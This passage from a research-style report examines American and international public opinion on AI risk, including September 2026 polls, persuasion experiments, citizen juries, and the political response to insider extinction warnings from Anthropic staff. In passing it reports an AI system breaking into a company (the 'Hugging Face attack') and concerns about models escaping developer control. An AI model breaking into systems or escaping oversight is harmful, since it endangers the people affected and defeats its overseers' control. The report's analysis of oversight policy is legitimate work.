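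Distrust of companies goes with strong support for outside control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Who Americans think should set the standards is less clear. The Straits Times reports that most respondents in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role. But CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, about two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure AI is used appropriately. Independent standards may be popular partly because the word "independent" rules out the companies without committing respondents to a particular authority. A poll that named METR, a federal agency and a UN panel as possible standard-setters would be more useful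 to a legislator, and might well find less agreement.

### The September 2026 polls

In September 2026, at least four major polls asked Americans about extinction or serious harm from AI, after AI researchers and executives had publicly warned about the danger.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of the Politico poll, conducted by the research firm Public First. In the poll, 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary, which adds these together to report that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That is accurate, but the total combines very different views, from seeing a moderate risk to being almost certain.

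In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Reuters/Ipsos poll also found 73%, but for people who worried that companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. A person could have that worry and still think extinction is absurd. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is also a lesser harm than extinction.

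| Poll | Dates in September | US adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 | 1,277 | Companies not doing enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried |
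| Quinnipiac | Published 30 | National sample | AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned |

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. A commenter in the forum thread *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that a question about how concerned you are that AI will end the human race can mean either how worried you are, given how likely you think this is, or how bad you think it would be if it happened. Nearly everyone should be very concerned in the second sense.

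Polls that ask about likelihood get much lower figures. In a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The poll came before the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings, so timing may explain part of the difference from the September results. But the wording probably explains more, because a person who puts the risk at 10% could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

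The answer options also affect how radical the public looks. When Politico asked whether to pause or continue developing more advanced AI, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow down. Some who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have preferred a slowdown. CBS also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

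### Did opinion move?

The September polls are weak evidence that the warnings frightened the public, because pollsters seldom asked the same question before and after the warnings. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time.

The September figures can be misleading without older polls for comparison. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), about as high as Quinnipiac's 73% three years later. The questions differ, but large majorities saying AI could be a threat are clearly not new.

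YouGov has repeatedly asked, in almost the same form, how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults YouGov (2023) surveyed were very or somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The figure was 43% in a smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November and 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reports. Concern rose again during 2025.

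By September 2026 there was a clear political split over whether AI might end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Politico's poll found a smaller gap. About 72% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 61% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and 17% of each group thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Together, these polls make it hard to still argue that AI is not a partisan issue, though the division is smaller than the one over climate science was in 2023.

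Broader measures suggest that views of AI worsened mostly before the summer of 2026. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI also rose, from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found hardly any change over a similar period, with 52% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% the year before.

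Answers to the Quinnipiac question about daily life give the best comparison of opinion before and after the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings, and they show no increase in pessimism. But a warning about extinction might change what people think of humanity's future without changing what they expect from a chatbot at work. The events probably made liberals more worried about extinction without changing most people's general opinion of AI. Pollsters would need to have asked the YouGov question in both August and late September to show whether the warnings were responsible.

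### Other countries

Much less is known about opinion elsewhere after the warnings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry was rising in Britain that September.

The broadest comparison of public trust in AI regulators is a Pew survey of 25 countries from spring 2025. In the median country, 55% of adults trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. Americans were nearly evenly divided, with 44% trusting their government and 47% not, which is consistent with Jasanoff's description of American public life as starting from distrust. Across the 25 countries, the median share who trusted the European Union to regulate AI was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The United States and China have the strongest AI industries but were the least trusted of the three abroad, so other countries may not simply accept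 their safety findings.

In a 2025 study, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues measured trust in scientists in general across 68 countries. The average was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People were more likely to consider scientists qualified (78%) than honest (57%), a milder version of how Americans see AI scientists. The study did not ask about AI scientists separately, so we can't tell whether people in other countries also trust them less than scientists in general.

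### Why people hold these views, how firmly, and whether they vote on them

Most polls offer a fixed list of answers, so they reveal little about people's reasons. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Someone could give that answer because they worry about jobs, extinction, what they have seen in films, or all three. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the article, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the *Terminator* films and said he could do nothing to control how AI evolves. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Researchers in the London survey also mentioned misuse far more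 often than rogue AI.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 Americans in 2024 and found that concern about AI was associated with gender, experience of tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science, and whether people favoured precaution over unrestricted innovation. These associations don't show what causes concern. Using AI a lot may reassure people, or people who fear it may avoid using it.

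People who are more familiar with AI are less worried about it in some polls and more worried in others. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the United States, compared with 29% of heavy users. But in YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. The first poll measured use of AI and the second measured self-reported knowledge, which people may overrate.

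The Annenberg survey is unusual because it measured how firmly people hold their views, by interviewing the same 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. Views were moderately stable, but many people gave a noticeably different answer four months later, even though the overall result hardly changed. Overall opinion shifted much more on a more concrete issue, with opposition to new data centres in people's own area rising from 49% to 61% over the same period.

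People are also less sure about specific policies than about general principles. In spring 2026, 75% of the 1,099 adults surveyed by YouGov (2026) wanted more regulation of AI, and 11% weren't sure. But when YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, the question Congress was debating, 30% weren't sure. A legislator who cites the 75% figure as support for a particular bill is overstating what the survey found.

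People can also worry about AI without voting on it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Even among voters who thought extinction was likely, about nine in ten left AI out. One reason may be that people expect AI to affect society more than their own lives. In the YouGov poll, 61% of respondents expected it to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Voters may also see no way to act on the worry, since few Americans in the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought either party was better at handling AI.

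By November, more than half of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 6%, because that question limited people to two top issues, while the exit poll let them say that many issues mattered. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so its figure could include many people who were voting about their electricity bills.

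## What changes people's minds about AI risk

Polls can show that worry about AI rose or fell, but seldom why. Experiments are better at showing what changes opinions, and several teams have used them to test warnings about AI. The warnings usually move people in the intended direction, but not by much. The researchers mostly measured opinions right after people read the warnings, so they can't say how much of the change remained a month later.

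### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed in subject but not in tone.

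The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings in 2024.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

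An asterisk marks an estimate that could be due to chance, after allowing for the number of tests.

Reading a few headlines about extinction evidently doesn't make people care less about immediate harms such as biased algorithms. The only drop was in May, in participants' ratings of the impact of immediate harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in June with a larger sample.

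The critics could still be right about institutions. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees have time for only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also describes the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

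Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants thought the immediate risks were more likely, but they rated the impact of both kinds about equally, which is strange given that existential risks include human extinction. Many people probably give any serious harm a high score, so the impact ratings aren't very informative.

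### Arguments, articles and news

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested which arguments about AI risk persuade people. It surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 points.

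One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that AI Impacts introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, although its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. People may therefore find a message compelling without changing their beliefs much. The ranking is very uncertain, however, because only about 45 people read each argument.

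An argument from expert opinion came last. It mentioned that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". A reader commenting on the results suggested that this number lowered participants' estimates, which is plausible because the median participant had started at 11%. Advocates who quote the 5% figure to alarm the public may reassure people who already thought the risk was higher.

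Counterarguments had a larger effect than any of this. In a small first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments in later rounds, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, and it calls the exercise "small and scrappy". Still, the reversal is a reason for caution about any study in which people hear only one side.

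In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether human-like language, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes how people see AI. In four groups, 815 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such language. The wording made little or no difference, and on 12 of 13 measures the combined data favoured no effect.

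A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare the group's answers before and after reading. A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are if there was a change than if there was none. The Bayes factor for whether AI is good or bad for society was 147,324, so readers almost certainly became more negative, but it does not directly measure how much more negative.

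Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. This result is less secure because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and asked everyone the same ones in the same order, so part of the drop could come from the questions. The data were inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the change one would most expect from such a packet. Comparing these readers with the people who read neutral articles would have been a stronger test, since answering the same survey twice might change some answers by itself.

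The content of the text thus mattered more than its vocabulary. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) report that even news without a warning can affect trust. In spring 2024, they randomly assigned 1,491 adults from a nationally representative American panel to read about advances in either AI or other science. Each person read three short texts, on language, medicine and dating, and rated how much they trusted each advance.

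People trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. But the texts differed in more than the presence of AI. In dating, one group read about chatbots as romantic partners and the other about the brain chemistry of love. A reader could dislike the chatbots and believe the brain research, whatever they thought of AI in general. The medical texts, about detecting cervical cancer and treating ovarian cancer, were the fairest comparison and showed the smallest gap. Feelings of excitement, fear, benefit and understanding statistically accounted for about 90% of that gap. Distrust of AI seems to depend heavily on what the AI is for, and campaigners may be wrong to treat it as fear of catastrophe.

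### A talk at Harvard

A speaker at a live event can make a much longer case than would fit in a survey. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both.

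The mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and 61% chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the event was. The two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so a few people near the middle could move the median by 20 points.

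People who said they knew little about the subject moved the most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about it before.)

Newcomers should change their views more, since people with little information have good reason to give new information more weight. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have learned more from the objections. This is possible, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers. If experts moved up as often as people who knew "a great deal", there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would. Field's experiment also found little movement among experts, but it too was small.

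Another problem is that the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. By then, someone whom Soares had just convinced might have felt that they had known very little beforehand, which could exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts.

The results are a poor guide to how the public would respond. The audience chose to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, people who distrust such warnings mostly did not attend, and half of those who came didn't complete both surveys. The audience's starting median estimate was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though some of that difference arose because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

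The study also had no control group, which would be a problem even if the audience had perfectly represented Americans. These 89 people gave higher answers after the event, but the survey can't show how much of the rise came from Soares's arguments and how much came from answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it. Soares also co-wrote the study and the book.

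A better study would be fairly easy to run. If a talk had more applicants than seats, the organisers could allocate the seats by lottery and survey winners and losers a month later. This would measure the talk's effect on people interested enough to apply, which is what someone planning more talks would want to know.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and Walter and colleagues found that Americans rate AI scientists below other scientists. Even so, randomised tests so far mostly suggest that who delivers a message doesn't matter much, though they haven't included the messengers who matter most for frontier AI.

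Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a positive message, a negative message or no message about AI's effect on the environment, and attributed each message to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's rating of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised the rating by about 20 points with either messenger. The choice of messenger made a detectable difference to only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted a fridge with AI.

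These shifts are much larger than those in the extinction experiments, probably because few people had firm views about AI's electricity use. The negative message raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only about 5 points on a 200-point scale, while the positive message raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by about 15 points. Brodeur and colleagues think the positive message may have had a larger effect because it was itself about saving energy in buildings. The negative message also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points, although it didn't mention catastrophe.

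*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for a different pair of messengers, an AI model and a human policy expert. Its 1,601 participants read arguments about public policies, such as a case against geoengineering. The arguments were equally persuasive whether the label credited the AI or the expert.

Both experiments gave people reasons along with the source's name. People who can judge the reasons themselves have less need to rely on the source. The source could matter much more when outsiders can't check the warning, as with one about a company's unreleased model.

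Nobody seems to have published a randomised comparison in which a company head, a former employee, an academic and an official make the same claim about catastrophic risk. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar experiment. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about an AI risk. Zhang randomly attributed the post to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. The dataset includes a description of the design but no findings, so other researchers would have to compare the sources themselves. With about 106 people per source, they could detect only fairly large differences, and Chinese readers may judge a government source quite differently from Americans.

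The available evidence on whether warnings from AI company heads persuade people comes from a consultancy, Engagious. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups in July and August in which liberal and conservative men and women used dials to register their reactions to a script. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Engagious reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, it replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and found that this made catastrophic risks seem much more plausible.

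This is little more than a lead for a proper experiment. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, name a client or mention random assignment. It was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could differences between the groups.

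The study also found that most participants hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack before their session. If most other Americans hadn't either, that would help explain why the attack had so little visible effect on opinion polls.

### Extinction or everyday harms?

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that three psychological barriers hinder warnings about it. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Warnings about jobs and children don't face these barriers. They point out that online searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low, while searches about AI regulation rose in August 2025 after news reports of suicides linked to chatbots. They want to use everyday concerns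 to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times, so they couldn't rate every message highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

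The experiments support part of this. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and in the AI Impacts poll, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised people's estimates more than arguments about hostile new agents. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that people block out extinction warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people take the risk somewhat more seriously, and the "Doomsday" packet made its readers view AI more negatively. There is also some doubt about the theory behind the first barrier, that reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview. Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on the theory, did not find the effect.

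Choosing a message as compelling also doesn't mean acting on it or even believing it, as AI Impacts' dummy argument about music shows. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups provide a better reason to doubt that the top-ranked theme, jobs, will produce the political action campaigners want. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Campaigners could test this by sending different messages to random groups and counting who signs a petition or contacts a legislator.

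Averages can mislead here too, because a campaign can succeed by moving a few people a lot instead of most people a little. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger drew many people into AI safety, though they consider such people unusual.

Concern about jobs also may not lead to the right policies. A worker who fears replacement may want retraining or limits on layoffs, neither of which makes a model less likely to escape its developer's control. Engagious weakly supports the campaigners on this point. Its participants backed safety tests, incident reports and an emergency off switch whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If this holds in a proper sample, advocates of such rules may not need to convince the public that extinction is possible. They would still need to do so for more drastic measures, such as a halt to development, which are hard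 to justify by everyday harms alone.

Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before the Hugging Face attack. Campaigners can now begin with a real event, and an AI system that breaks into a company is much less abstract than one that ends humanity. Repeating the test with such a message would be cheap. Comparisons with other dangers might be less helpful. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected a well-known statement that ranked AI extinction risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It warned that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, though its data didn't clearly show one.

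### Citizen juries

A survey experiment measures people's first reactions, while a citizen jury, sometimes called a citizens' assembly or council, is meant to show what people would think after learning about a subject and discussing it for several days. Organisers choose members partly by lot so that the group roughly matches the population. Experts brief the members, who are asked to make joint recommendations.

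In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe a jury they ran in Brussels on whether and how an AI system should distribute electricity during a shortage. Their project was about AI, so they had told the facilitators to discourage the question of whether to use it at all, which left the jury to discuss only how. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

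The members were not a random sample of the city either. About 100 people volunteered in response to online and street campaigns, and an algorithm picked 20 of them to balance the group. The algorithm could balance only the characteristics the organisers gave it, and many volunteers were already interested in AI or civic affairs. Fourteen members came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, twelve to the second and nine to the last. The organisers paid members and held the sessions at weekends, but three full days is still a large commitment.

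A computer scientist and a legal scholar briefed the jury, which also got a folder of reading. Local energy-sharing groups could have spoken but didn't, partly for logistical reasons and partly, Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit, because of the organisers' own assumptions about who counts as an expert. Jurors wrote stories about good and bad futures and had to choose which of two imaginary households should get power. They found the choice painful, and Pop Stefanija and Heyman concluded from the discussion that some choices like this may be too complex for an AI system to settle.

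The jury's conclusions left out that doubt. The jury produced seven principles, including that the system must meet everyone's basic needs, favour the disadvantaged, let people object, and never cut off power without checking the situation first. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concede that the list resembles the abstract principles that expert committees write, which the jury was supposed to improve on. The system existed only as an idea, so nobody could answer the jurors' questions about how it would work. Juries on frontier AI would often have the same problem, since the most worrying systems don't exist yet.

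In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) describe two British juries, each with 18 people, that spent five days choosing between AI systems. The more accurate systems were worse at explaining their decisions. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, jurors preferred accuracy. For job applications and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much. Officials can use this result because it shows that one rule for all uses would be a mistake.

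The framing also limited these juries, because they had to accept a conflict between accuracy and explanation that some computer scientists dispute. Cynthia Rudin, for example, has argued that for many important decisions, a model that people can understand is about as accurate as one they can't. A juror who agreed with her would have wanted a fourth option, a system that was both accurate and understandable.

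A broader question gives jurors more freedom. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the 50 members of its Citizens' Biometrics Council what was and wasn't acceptable in the use of technologies such as facial recognition, so they could reject a use outright. Members went well beyond advice on product design, calling for stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards.

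None of these juries considered whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A jury that did would depend even more on its briefings, because jurors have no experience of their own against which to judge what the experts tell them. AI Impacts' participants changed their views in opposite directions depending on whether they saw counterarguments, and jurors might do the same. Organisers could check by running several juries on the same question with different expert witnesses. If the juries reached similar conclusions, a government could be fairly confident that these reflected the jurors' views rather than those of the experts who briefed them.

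## The insider warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. Researchers have mostly tested warnings about AI on much smaller audiences, made up of survey participants who read a short text.

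An insider warning is a public statement of danger by someone who works, or recently worked, at a company building the technology. Two current Anthropic employees quickly followed Coxon's warning with their own. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years", according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

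The three claims differ. Coxon mainly reported what other people believe, Hubinger gave his own probability for a period ending in 2036, and Marks said only that something could happen, which is compatible with any probability above zero. None of them described a danger from existing models. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Hubinger said current models were not an extinction threat, and that Coxon told CNN the same. Coxon fears systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such systems.

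### The response in Washington

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who was negotiating an AI bill, said it was clear that "we need to act now and not wait".

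Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was working on the same bill and called the danger "scary stuff" on television. He also shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, disagreed with Coxon and said people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

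President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction and worried about losing the AI race to China, The Indian Express reports. Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. On 14 September Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

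House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. He also said he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

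Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests, and outsiders would struggle to tell which result meant more.

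### What Congress did with its bills

Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety between the resignation and early December. The most developed proposal was the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require audits of large developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would also stop states from imposing certain new duties on developers, which reduced its support among Democrats and safety advocates.

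On 19 November, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

The Senate bill that Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, looked promising at first but soon stalled. Under the draft described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test their products. Two days after the resignation, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators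 might introduce a bill the following week. By 16 September, the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). On 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed the accord, their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* reported that the talks were at a standstill.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Cruz now hopes for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. As of 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every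 member votes, so they will need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

### The UN panel's earlier warning

Ten weeks before Coxon resigned, the UN's scientific panel on AI, with far more institutional backing, warned that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI. At the launch, Bengio added that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", as dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports.

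The Trump administration opposed a UN role in governing AI before the panel wrote anything, and neither warning seems to have changed its position. In February, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and complained that the UN's AI forum maintained an "atmosphere of fear", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. A State Department official rejected global governance again six days before the panel's report came out, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios repeated the position at the UN Security Council two weeks after Coxon's resignation, according to News' *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

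Members of Congress issued a rush of statements after the September warning, but nothing similar seems to have followed the panel's report. Members introduced two bills on frontier AI three weeks after the report, but one, the FRONTIER Act, had circulated in draft since early June. The other would require a "kill switch" for shutting down advanced systems. WLRN links the summer's bills particularly to the Hugging Face attack.

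Coxon's warning may have persuaded politicians more than the panel's for reasons other than its coming from a named insider. The panel reported that methods of control were missing, while Coxon wrote about everyone dying by 2030. The Hugging Face attack happened between the two warnings, so in September legislators already had a real case in mind. The elections were also eight weeks away by then, compared with four months when the panel reported. Nobody has separated these causes by testing the same claim from a panel and from a former employee.

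### Why an insider might be believed

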